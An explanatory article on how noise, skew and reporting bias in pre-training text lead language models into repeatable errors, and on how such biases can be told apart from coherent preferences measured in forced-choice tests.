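# Pre-training noise, systematic error and the preferences of language models over states of the world

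## What do noise, bias and preference mean for a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train the network on a very large body of writing, most of it scraped from the web, and then train it further to work as an assistant like ChatGPT or Claude. The writing contains mistakes, and some groups of people wrote far more of it than others. One line of research studies how these faults affect the model's answers, where some fade and others reappear as errors that always point in the same direction. A more recent line asks a model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and checks whether thousands of such choices form a consistent ranking. The two lines overlap because a bias absorbed from the training text can look exactly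 like a preference in any single answer. Telling them apart takes some statistics and decision theory.

### From text to probabilities

Researchers call the pieces of text tokens. A common word usually has its own token in the model's vocabulary, while an uncommon word is split into several. In the extreme case, a word is split into single characters or bytes, according to the lecture notes for *COMS 4705*, a natural language processing course at Columbia University.

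Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate one step of prediction in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, using a vocabulary of only four words. Given the text "So long and thanks for", the network assigns a score of 1.2 to "all", 0.9 to "the", 0.1 to "your" and −0.5 to "that". The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. To write text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

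Training uses the same probabilities. At each position in the training text, the cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. In the example, the loss is 0.82 if "all" comes next and 2.53 if "that" does. The training algorithm averages the loss over many positions and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average.

What probabilities make that average as low as it can go? Imagine a context that occurs 100 times in the training text, with "all" following it 70 times and "the" 30 times. A model that gives "all" the probability p, and "the" the rest, has an average loss of

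L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61. A less confident model with p = 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a more confident one with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.76. The same holds for a vocabulary of any size, because the average loss is the text's unpredictability, which no model can change, plus a measure of the gap between the model's probabilities and the text's frequencies, which is zero only when the two are equal. So the model that minimises the loss reproduces the conditional frequencies of the training text, whether or not the text is true.

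A real network can only approximate this ideal, because most long contexts occur only once and the network has to generalise from similar ones instead of counting. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the trained network as an approximation to the distribution of its training text, and notes that an exact match would require a prohibitive amount of data.

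### Base models, post-training and temperature

Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, is next-token prediction on a huge corpus. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training, which is everything that comes after, into two steps. In instruction tuning, developers continue training with the cross-entropy loss on instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, they take two candidate continuations, usually have people mark one as accepted and the other as rejected, and train the model to produce the accepted kind by reinforcement learning or another reward-based method. The argument about frequencies applies to instruction tuning, but the frequencies are those of the instruction data. It doesn't apply to training on rewards, where the best policy may be to give the highest-scoring answer every time.

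Users and developers can also change the probabilities after training, through a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by a number τ before it applies softmax. Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example shows the effect:

| Next token | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
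| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

At a temperature of 1, the sampled tokens follow the model's probability distribution. At temperatures near zero, the program almost always picks the most probable token, even if its probability is only 0.44. In a study of bias or preference, an answer that never changes at low temperature may therefore be only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

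### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies with which it turns out to be right. Kalai and colleagues borrow a picture from the statistician Philip Dawid: a weather forecaster is calibrated if, among all the days on which the forecast gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained on about 30%, and likewise for every other percentage. For a model that answers questions, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) writes the condition as

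Pr(Y = ŷ | P̂ = β) = β,

where ŷ is the model's answer, Y the correct one and P̂ the model's confidence. It is a modest requirement. A forecaster who announces the yearly average every morning satisfies it and is of no use to anyone. It also pools all questions that share a confidence level, so a model can be overconfident on one topic and underconfident on another and still pass.

Pre-training tends to produce calibration without anyone aiming for it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them, moving a little probability away from its top answer on those questions would lower the loss, and pre-training should already have found so easy an improvement. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this type exists. The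 explanation assumes that pre-training finds all such improvements. This assumption is fairly weak, but it requires the model to have some internal estimate of how its answers will be distributed before it starts to write one.

They then ran more than 650 tests on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, mostly towards overconfidence. A comparison of three models from the same lineage points to preference training as the cause. The base model and the one tuned on example responses with cross-entropy were better calibrated, while the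 one that had also gone through preference training was far off. On the mathematics problems, reasoning step by step before answering also worsened calibration, even in base models. Kalai and colleagues reprint a similar, earlier result from OpenAI, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

### Noise, skew and systematic error

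One faulty bathroom scale reads up to a kilo or so too high or too low, with no pattern. Another always reads two kilos too high. If someone steps on the first scale 100 times, the average will be very close to their true weight, because the errors cancel. On the second scale, the average will still be two kilos too high. Its consistency also makes it seem like the better scale, and only a comparison with a known weight would reveal the error.

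Training text contains both random noise and skew, though the word "noise" often covers both. Borenstein (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, finds no universally accepted definition of noise. In Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, it is a random disturbance that makes a message harder to decode. The wrong letters that software introduces when it reads a scanned newspaper come close to that. Researchers have also applied the word to slang, dialect and historical spelling, which aren't random and carry information about the writer. It is clearer to use "random noise" only for corruption that favours no particular wrong answer, and "skew" for text that departs in one direction from the world or from the population of speakers. For example, Jurafsky and Martin note that authors from the United States and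 other developed countries produce a disproportionate share of training data, which probably tilts what a model generates towards their perspectives and topics.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters to a next-token predictor. A bridge opened in 1890, and 100 documents in the corpus mention the year. If scanning errors have garbled ten of them, each into a different wrong year, a model that matches the frequencies gives 1890 a probability of 0.90 and each wrong year 0.01. At low temperature it always answers correctly. Now suppose instead that 60 of the documents copied the year 1880 from one careless encyclopaedia. The same model gives 1880 a probability of 0.60, and at low temperature it is wrong every time. The loss function treated both sets of documents alike. (A real network keeps no separate tally for each bridge, so the division is never quite this clean.)

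Efforts to remove noise from training data can introduce bias. Developers filter toxic language out of web text before training, but Jurafsky and Martin report that the classifiers used for this mistakenly flag harmless text by speakers of minority dialects such as African American English. Such a filter removes some abuse but also makes text by these speakers scarcer in the corpus.

A systematic error is an error in a model's answers that recurs in the same direction when someone repeats or rephrases the question. Skewed text is one source of such errors, but not the only one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3, always too many. They don't suspect that false statements about the word's spelling caused the error. The model was poorly suited to this task, and part of the difficulty is that the word can reach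 a model as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters.

### Preferences and utility functions

An answer can only be an error if the question has a right answer. Many questions that people ask models have none, and for those "bias" only means a tendency to favour some answers over others. Decision theory gives criteria for whether these tendencies are consistent with one another, and *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models using forced choices. A prompt describes two states of the world in a sentence each, labels them A and B, asks which the model would prefer and allows only the letter as a reply. A preference here is a pattern in such replies, and the term does not imply that the model feels or wants anything.

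Mazeika and colleagues study language models' preferences over outcomes such as global poverty rates declining by 10%, a new species being discovered in the Amazon rainforest, and "you" receiving a kayak. They call a model's preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for every pair of outcomes, the model either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, for any three outcomes, a model that prefers the first to the second and the second to the third also prefers the first to the third.

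If the preferences over a set like this are coherent, they have a utility function, which gives each outcome x a number U(x) such that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x is preferred to y. A model that ranks the fall in poverty first, the species second and the kayak last could have utilities of 10, 4 and 1, or equally 1,000, 3 and −7, because only the order matters. The term has nothing to do with utilitarian ethics, since a selfish ranking can have a utility function too.

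Suppose the model picks the fall in poverty over the new species, the new species over the kayak, and the kayak over the fall in poverty. No utility function can represent this preference cycle, because it would need U(poverty) > U(species) > U(kayak) > U(poverty), and no number is greater than itself. Three outcomes make three pairs, and if the model always picks one side, there are eight possible patterns of choice. Six are rankings and two are cycles, so even choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle only a quarter of the time. Consistent choices among three outcomes are therefore weak evidence that a model has a ranking, and a test of coherence needs many such sets of three.

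A further condition concerns risk. Decision theorists call a set of outcomes with probabilities attached a lottery. Preferences have the expected utility property if the utility of a lottery equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities: U(L) = E[U(o)]. Suppose the fall in poverty has a utility of 10, the discovery of a species 4 and the kayak 1. An even chance of the fall in poverty or the kayak then has a utility of 5.5, so the model should choose that gamble over the certain discovery of a species. If the discovery had a utility of 9 instead, the three outcomes would keep the same ranking, but the model should refuse the gamble. This condition is harder to meet because it depends on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order.

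### Leanings without a ranking

A model can have strong, repeatable leanings and still have no utility function. In the preference cycle above, each choice might come from a different part of the training text. Writers who compare poverty relief with scientific discovery may tend to favour relief, nature writers may rate a new species above any sports equipment, and the cheerful tone of product reviews may lead a model to choose a kayak over a dry statistic. A model that had absorbed all three habits could give the same three answers a hundred times, and they would still form a cycle. A simpler case is a model that always answers "A", whatever the options are. Every preference it seems to express reverses when the experimenter swaps the order of the options.

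Conversely, a model that chooses the fall in poverty over the kayak in 80 samples out of 100 is noisy, but its underlying ranking may still be perfectly consistent. Steadiness on a single question is separate from consistency across questions, so even a strong bias does not by itself show that a model has a utility function. A consistent ranking does not rule out bias either, because the ranking might have come from the pre-training text.

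In their first figure, Mazeika and colleagues contrast two readings of what models do in such tests. In the first, "Biased Responses", which they attribute to earlier work, AI systems' preferences are random and meaningless, biased training data shapes their outputs, and the systems are passive tools that follow instructions. In their own reading, "Emergent Values", the preferences come from coherent value systems, utility maximisation shapes the outputs, and AI systems are acquiring their own goals and values. They base this reading on experiments in which larger models' choices fitted a utility function better.

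Each reading combines claims that could be true separately. One groups random preferences, which are like a scale that wobbles, with biased preferences, which are like a scale that always reads heavy. Random preferences would produce cycles about as often as coin tosses would, while biased ones would produce steady choices that may or may not be coherent with each other. The other reading combines giving coherent answers to a questionnaire with acting to maximise the same utilities. A model might rank 500 outcomes without a single cycle and then book a flight or edit a file in a way that bears no relation to the ranking.

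## When does noise in the training text become a repeatable error?

In the bridge example, ten scattered scanning errors did no harm at low temperature, but 60 copies of one wrong date made the model give the wrong date every time. A short formula applies the same comparison to a whole vocabulary and shows which phrases are most at risk.

### Noise that spreads over the whole vocabulary

Suppose some process replaces a share e of the tokens in a corpus with tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. In a given context, let p(w) be the probability that the token w comes next in the clean text, and let u(w) be 1 divided by the size of the vocabulary. The next token is untouched with probability 1 − e and random with probability e, so w now follows that context with frequency

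q(w) = (1 − e) p(w) + e·u(w).

The model that minimises the cross-entropy loss learns q. (Corruption also hits the context itself at times, and the formula describes the contexts that survive intact.) Take e = 0.1, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context with three plausible continuations:

| Next token | Clean text | 10% noise, τ = 1 | 10% noise, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct token | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
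| first rival | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| second rival | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| each other token | 0 | 0.000002 | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| all other tokens together | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0000005 |

The noise lowers the correct token's probability by six percentage points. That loss and the rivals' losses are spread over almost 50,000 other tokens, none of which gains enough to overtake the correct token or its rivals. The ranking can't change for any e below 1, because the formula multiplies every probability by the same factor and then adds the same constant. At temperatures near zero, the model therefore gives the same answers it would have given after training on clean text.

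Sampling at temperature 1, however, often produces junk tokens. Each one has a negligible probability, but together they total 10%, so a 20-token sample has only a 12% chance of containing none. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which reduces the chance of drawing a junk token to less than one in a million. Noise of this type also makes the model less confident, which raises its loss on clean text by −ln 0.9, or 0.105 per token.

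### Corruption that repeats

Now let the corruption fall on only k wrong forms, in equal parts. Each wrong form gets a probability of e/k, while the correct one keeps (1 − e)p. A wrong form overtakes the correct one when

e/k > (1 − e)p.

Suppose a rare technical phrase occurs five times in the corpus and three of the copies are garbled. Then e is 0.6, and p is 1 because the clean text has only one continuation. If scanning garbled the three copies in different ways, each wrong form has a probability of 0.2 and the correct form has 0.4, so the model gets the phrase right every time at temperature 0. If all three copies have the same mistake, the wrong form has a probability of 0.6, and the model produces it every time at that temperature.

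Decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text, can make the more probable form even more common. A garbled form with a probability of 60% appears in 60% of samples at temperature 1, in 69% at 0.5 and in 98% at 0.1. Voting has a similar effect. A program that samples 25 answers and keeps the most common one returns the garbled form about 85% of the time. If only two of the five copies had the error, low temperatures and voting would suppress it instead. Because both methods reinforce whichever form is more common in the training text, getting the same answer again is not evidence that it is true.

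Rare phrases are the most exposed. Suppose scanning software misreads a certain pair of letters in 10% of cases, always in the same way. A phrase with five independent copies has a 0.9% chance that at least three are wrong, while for a phrase with 50 copies the chance of a garbled majority is practically zero. Among 10,000 phrases with five copies each, about 86 would end up mostly wrong. Reposting raises the risk, since ten websites that copy one bad scan supply ten occurrences of one mistake. (Someone could also plant the repeated text on purpose.)

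### GPT-2 models trained on gibberish

Web crawlers pick up gibberish when they decode a page with the wrong character set, run into anti-crawling defences or land on abandoned sites. To measure its effect, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, pre-trained 124-million-parameter copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch. Their clean corpus was OpenWebText, 8 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They added random tokens to it until noise made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the total. They drew these tokens almost uniformly, except that about 100 came up more often than the rest, as happens in real gibberish.

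Training didn't collapse, even with 20% noise. On clean test text, 5% noise raised the loss by about 0.2%, and 20% noise raised it by about 1%. On text from arXiv and Wikipedia, the models trained with uniform noise did slightly better than the model trained on clean text. Ru and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and leave it for further work.

These increases are smaller than the formula for token-by-token corruption would give. With e = 0.05 it implies a rise of 0.051. Ru and colleagues also trained a 774-million-parameter model with 5% noise, and its loss was only 0.01 to 0.03 above that of the clean model at the three checkpoints they list. The difference comes from where the noise sits. In their corpus it forms long stretches of pure gibberish, separate from the sentences. The share of noise that matters for a prediction is the share within that context,

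e(x) = e·n(x) / [e·n(x) + (1 − e)·c(x)],

where n(x) and c(x) are the frequencies of the context x in the noise and in the clean text. A sequence such as "So long and thanks for" almost never turns up in random tokens, so e(x) is close to zero, and the network can predict the next word as if the gibberish didn't exist. After a run of nonsense, e(x) is close to one, and it can spread its bets over the vocabulary.

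The effect on practical tasks is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. Ru and colleagues froze the models and trained small classifiers on their internal features, for four tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Noise in pre-training | Linear classifier | Two-layer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| none | 71.16 | 71.02 |
| 1% | 71.28 | 71.55 |
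| 5% | 71.13 | 70.93 |
| 20% | 71.26 | 71.26 |
| 5%, Gaussian | 69.78 | 71.08 |

The near-uniform noise made no visible difference. The drop of about 1.5 points that Ru and colleagues report occurred in the last model. Its noise followed a bell curve over the token numbers, so about 95% of it came from some 2,000 of the 50,256 tokens. Concentrated noise may damage a model's internal features more than uniform noise does, but the evidence for this is weak, because the drop disappears with the two-layer classifier and most of it comes from a single task.

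### Why the loss barely moves

Ru and colleagues explain the small effect with a result they call Proposition 1. Start with a model trained on clean text. On average it gives clean tokens a probability p_c and noise tokens a much smaller one, p_n. (The averages are geometric, so the two losses are −ln p_c and −ln p_n.) When training continues on the mixture, the model can improve its predictions of the noise at some expense to the clean text. Say it gives up an amount d on clean text and gains d/k on noise. The loss on the mixture is then

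−(1 − e) ln(p_c − d) − e ln(p_n + d/k).

At d = 0, the slope of this expression is (1 − e)/p_c − e/(k·p_n). If the slope isn't negative, every concession to the noise raises the total loss, and the clean model is still the best one. This is the case when

e ≤ k·p_n / (p_c + k·p_n).

Above that threshold, if k stays constant, the best concession is d = e·p_c − (1 − e)·k·p_n. This is always less than e·p_c, so the average probability of a clean token falls by a smaller fraction than e, the share of noise in the corpus. The token-by-token formula, in which clean probabilities fall by the full fraction e, is the limiting case.

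Whether noise affects the model depends on k, which measures how much a gain on the noise worsens the model's predictions of clean text. It should be high for uniform noise, because there is nothing to learn beyond "any token is equally likely". In the experiments, the loss on the noise fell very slowly, and measured values of k were well above 1. But k may need to be much higher. With a loss of 2.9 on clean text and a p_n of 1 in 50,000, the most that a model can average on uniform noise, k would have to exceed about 145 for 5% noise to have no effect. Ru and colleagues also predicted that Gaussian noise would harm the loss on clean text less than uniform noise does, because Gaussian noise is easier to predict, which makes p_n larger. Their experiments supported this prediction.

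The proof assumes that clean text and noise never overlap. This is reasonable for pages of gibberish, but it excludes a garbled word in an otherwise sound sentence, as in the five-copy phrase. The proposition also describes the best possible model, which training may not find. Ru and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models and two artificial types of noise, and reply that the proposition assumes nothing about the architecture or the distribution of the data. This addresses the concern about model size better than the concern about noise, since nothing guarantees a high k for real web junk.

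An average can also hide errors on rare phrases. If 10,000 rare phrases occur five times each, they account for 50,000 of OpenWebText's 8 billion tokens, or less than 0.001%. A model could get them all wrong without any visible change in its loss.

### When noise displaces useful text

Readable junk may be more harmful than gibberish. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li studied how much knowledge a model can store, as part of their *Physics of Language Models* series. Low-quality data can cut this capacity by a factor of up to 20, according to Ru and colleagues' account of the study. Such text probably has a low k in Proposition 1, because it contains patterns that a model can learn to predict by using parameters that could have held facts.

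Even random text harms a model when it replaces useful text. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced a share of the sequences in C4, a filtered web corpus, with uniform random tokens. They then measured how well a 1-billion-parameter model predicted the last word of story passages. The model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among, rose from 114 without noise to 160 with 15% noise.

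This looks worse than Ru and colleagues' result, but the training runs were very different. The GPT-2 models processed about 197 billion tokens, or about 24 passes through the same corpus, so each clean page came up many times. The 1-billion-parameter model processed only about 1.6 billion tokens, so if noise displaced a clean sequence, the model was probably never trained on that sequence.

Guo and colleagues wanted to make models more tolerant of such noise without cleaning the data. Their method adds a short stage before pre-training, in which the model learns to predict sequences from 1,000 small recurrent neural networks with random weights. (A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a running internal state.) The sequences look like noise, but each token depends on earlier ones. After 65 million tokens of this, the 1-billion-parameter model needed up to 49% less natural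 text to match the final loss of a model without the extra stage. Here are the perplexities on the story task:

| Share of noise | Without the extra stage | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 113.7 | 76.5 |
| 5% | 130.0 | 83.1 |
| 10% | 141.8 | 86.6 |
| 15% | 159.7 | 94.2 |

The extra stage lowers perplexity by 33% on clean text and by 41% at 15% noise, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on noise. In smaller models of 160 million parameters, it reduced loss on clean test text by 0.026 without noise and by 0.052 with 50% noise. The first stage gave almost no benefit when it used unstructured random tokens, or sequences that copied only the recurrent networks' statistics for single tokens, pairs and triples, so the longer-range structure seems to matter.

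The experiments also suggest how gibberish interferes with learning. Language models use a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier tokens when they predict the next one. During noisy pre-training, ordinary models relied increasingly on corrupted tokens to predict other corrupted tokens, which Guo and colleagues call noise self-modeling. Models with the extra stage did this more at first but quickly stopped. The largest models tested had 1 billion parameters, and nobody knows yet how the effect scales.

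### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

In November 2022, a pseudonymous Russian chemist commented on the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper about wastewater. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique, but vegetative electron microscopy doesn't exist. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent papers, then found the phrase in several others. He suspected it came from a two-column article from 1959 in which "vegetative" is in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that ignored the gap between the columns would have joined the words.

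Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, looked for the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in language models. They name two sources for it. Scanning merged the columns in two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. Decades later, the phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Errors add up instead of cancelling when they produce the same wrong form, as these two unrelated accidents did.

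To test which models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues had them continue snippets of the original papers. GPT-2 and BERT, an early Google model, didn't produce it. GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in later models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. In one test of GPT-3.5, the top 17 completions all contained the phrase and were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. At temperature 1 the model could still give other answers, but near zero it would produce the phrase every time. Based on what they knew of each model's training data, Snoswell and colleagues concluded that the models most likely learned the phrase from CommonCrawl, a vast public archive of scraped web pages.

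Part of this account is conjecture. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so nobody outside can count how often the garbled form occurs in it. GPT-3 was also much larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, so the difference between them could reflect size as well as data. The prompts matter too, because a snippet from one of the affected papers recreates the context in which the garbled form is common. In ordinary sentences about microscopes, "scanning" is far more common, and nothing in the test suggests that these models would usually get it wrong there.

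Still, the phrase has been hard to remove. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it. Springer Nature had retracted one, and Elsevier first defended the wording in another as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", then issued a correction. Filtering the phrase out of training data by keyword would also delete the articles that explain it is nonsense. And if researchers use chatbots to write papers, they can put a model's error back on the web, which raises e for the next model.

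### Errors that clean text would not prevent

Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated language model would make errors even if developers deleted every false statement from its training corpus. In their proof, they compare writing statements with the simpler task of sorting them into valid ones and errors.

Let E be the set of plausible errors and V the set of valid statements, and write |E| and |V| for their sizes. Half of the items in the sorting test are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly from E. Any language model can serve as a sorter: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. If err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_sort is the share of test items it sorts wrongly, then

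err ≥ 2·err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration at this one threshold. It is the difference between how often the model's statements pass it and how often statements in the training text do.

In the proof, each half of the test has a weight of one half, so 2·err_sort is the share of errors that pass the threshold plus the share of valid text that fails it. Every error that passes has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors that pass can't exceed the model's total probability of writing one of those errors. The share of valid text that fails is within δ of the probability that the model writes something below the threshold. At most |V| valid statements are below the threshold, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they contribute at most |V|/|E| to that probability, and errors contribute the rest. The errors above and below the threshold have a total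 probability of err, so adding the terms gives the bound 2·err_sort ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ.

A person's birthday can't be inferred from their name, so no sorter can recognise a correct birthday that is missing from the training text. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small, and δ is also small because pre-training tends to produce calibrated models. The lower bound on err is therefore high for birthdays. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, although his birthday is in autumn.

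Kalai and colleagues estimate a minimum rate for such errors with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The method uses the facts seen only once to estimate how often unseen facts will come up. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a corpus concern people whose birthdays appear only once, the next mention outside the corpus has about a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday the corpus doesn't contain. A calibrated model has to make statements about seen and unseen people in similar proportions, and it can only guess the birthdays of the unseen ones. So its error rate should be at least about 20%, even if it has memorised every birthday in the corpus.

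The exact theorem subtracts several terms from this figure. One is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% instead of 20% for a million examples, and about 18% for 100 million. The guarantee holds with 99% probability and applies only to facts that follow no pattern.

Models also err when they are badly suited to a task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two. It can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "out of", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. If the two are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, even if its training text is clean. Better models fix this type of error. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spells out DEEPSEEK letter by letter and correctly counts one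 D, unlike DeepSeek-V3.

The three birthdays are random errors, like the readings of the wobbling scale, because each attempt gave a different date. At temperature 0 they would look systematic. If one date had a probability of 0.4% and the other 364 slightly less, the model would return that date every time, although no text supports it. Rephrasing the question or raising the temperature should scatter such answers. An error should persist through both changes if it arises because most of the relevant training text is garbled in the same way.

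### Can a model just say that it doesn't know?

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never makes such errors, and neither does a database that answers a fixed list of questions and declines the rest. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A model that declines everything has a very large δ, because its output no longer resembles its training text. Post-training could move a model in that direction.

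"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that developers mostly reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Of ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score. The paper proposes stating a confidence level t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability c then expects to score c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t), which is positive only if c is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so bluffing rarely helps. Web search helps with missing facts, but under the usual scoring a model still does best to guess whenever the search fails.

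Another objection concerns the meaning of "fact". The 2025 proof grew out of earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework counts anything that can occur in the training distribution as a fact and has no other notion of truth. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. "Vegetative electron microscopy" would count as a fact for any model whose corpus contains it.

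The 2025 version avoids part of this problem. It lets E be any set of errors and assumes that the training text contains none of them, so a factual error can't have come from the corpus. But that assumption also removes garbled phrases from the analysis. Kalai and colleagues mention errors copied from the corpus under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", but don't treat them formally because they consider the statistics self-evident. They expect dirty text to push error rates above their bounds, and note that post-training reduces some copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. People know about those errors and can train against them. Snoswell and colleagues found the microscopy phrase in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 after both had been through post-training.

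## How does the frequency of text distort facts and reasoning?

A corpus with no garbled phrases or false statements would still be skewed, because writers mention some things far more often than others. A model that reproduces these frequencies can misjudge how common things are. The skew also affects tasks that seem unrelated to frequency, such as decoding a cipher or answering a riddle.

### Reporting bias

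People seldom write that grass is green, because readers already know it. In 2013 Gordon and Van Durme described the resulting mismatch between how often text mentions things and how often they occur, which is called reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats one of their examples, that motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes but the news mentions plane crashes far more. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) links leaving out the obvious to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

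An invented example shows how far accurate sentences can mislead. Suppose that 95% of sheep are white and 5% are black, and that writers mention the colour of 2% of the white sheep they write about and 60% of the black ones. A thousand sheep then produce 19 mentions of white and 30 of black, so 61% of the colour words are "black". In general,

odds in text = odds in the world × ratio of reporting rates.

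Here the world has 1 black sheep for every 19 white ones, but black sheep are reported at 30 times the rate of white ones, so the text has 30 reports of black sheep for every 19 of white. A model could be perfectly calibrated on this text and still badly overestimate the share of sheep that are black.

*The World of an Octopus* compared people's answers about the typical colours of objects with the colour words in large text corpora. On nearly all its measures, the text matched people's answers less well for objects with a single typical colour, which writers have least reason to mention. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), text also overrepresents unlikely events, which makes it harder for a model to tell them from likely ones. People who depend on language for such information are affected too. Blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals, for example,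 reflect how little sighted people say about those colours.

Larger models show less of at least one form of this bias. Earlier studies had found that small models such as GPT-2 amplified it. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested the much larger GPT-3 and Google's PaLM on the typical colours of objects and found that their answers were closer to human judgments. A plausible reason is that word frequencies depend on context, and larger models are better at telling contexts apart. "We saw a black" may be a common way to start a sentence about a sheep, but "most sheep are" probably continues with "white". Liu and colleagues tested only colour, and they limit their conclusion to biases that come from words occurring close together.

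### Rare facts

Text also covers some facts far more often than others. To measure how this affects accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pre-training documents relevant to each question in several quiz datasets. They used software to identify the people, places and other entities in a text, and counted a document as relevant if it contained the entities in both the question and its answer. For a question about where a painter was born, a relevant document would name both the painter and the town.

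Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions more accurately when the training text contained more relevant documents. The pattern held across several datasets, corpora and model sizes, up to 176 billion parameters. They also report evidence that the relationship is causal, which matters because questions about famous people might be easier for other reasons. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to become competitive on questions with little support in the training text.

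Retrieval works better. A program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues found that this made the model depend less on having seen a fact many times in training. Retrieval can't help when no document contains the answer or the search fails to find one that does.

Later papers also report that language models are weak on rare facts. *CoLoTa* (2025) cites two further groups, led by Sun and Mallen, that built datasets of such facts and found that models memorise them less well. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that scale has improved average performance, but that failures persist on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge. It synthesises earlier studies, so it is weak evidence about the newest models.

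### Popular falsehoods

Some frequent text is also false. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, across 38 categories including health, law and finance, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model tested answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Because the questions were chosen to invite mistakes, the 58% isn't an estimate of how often the model was right in general.

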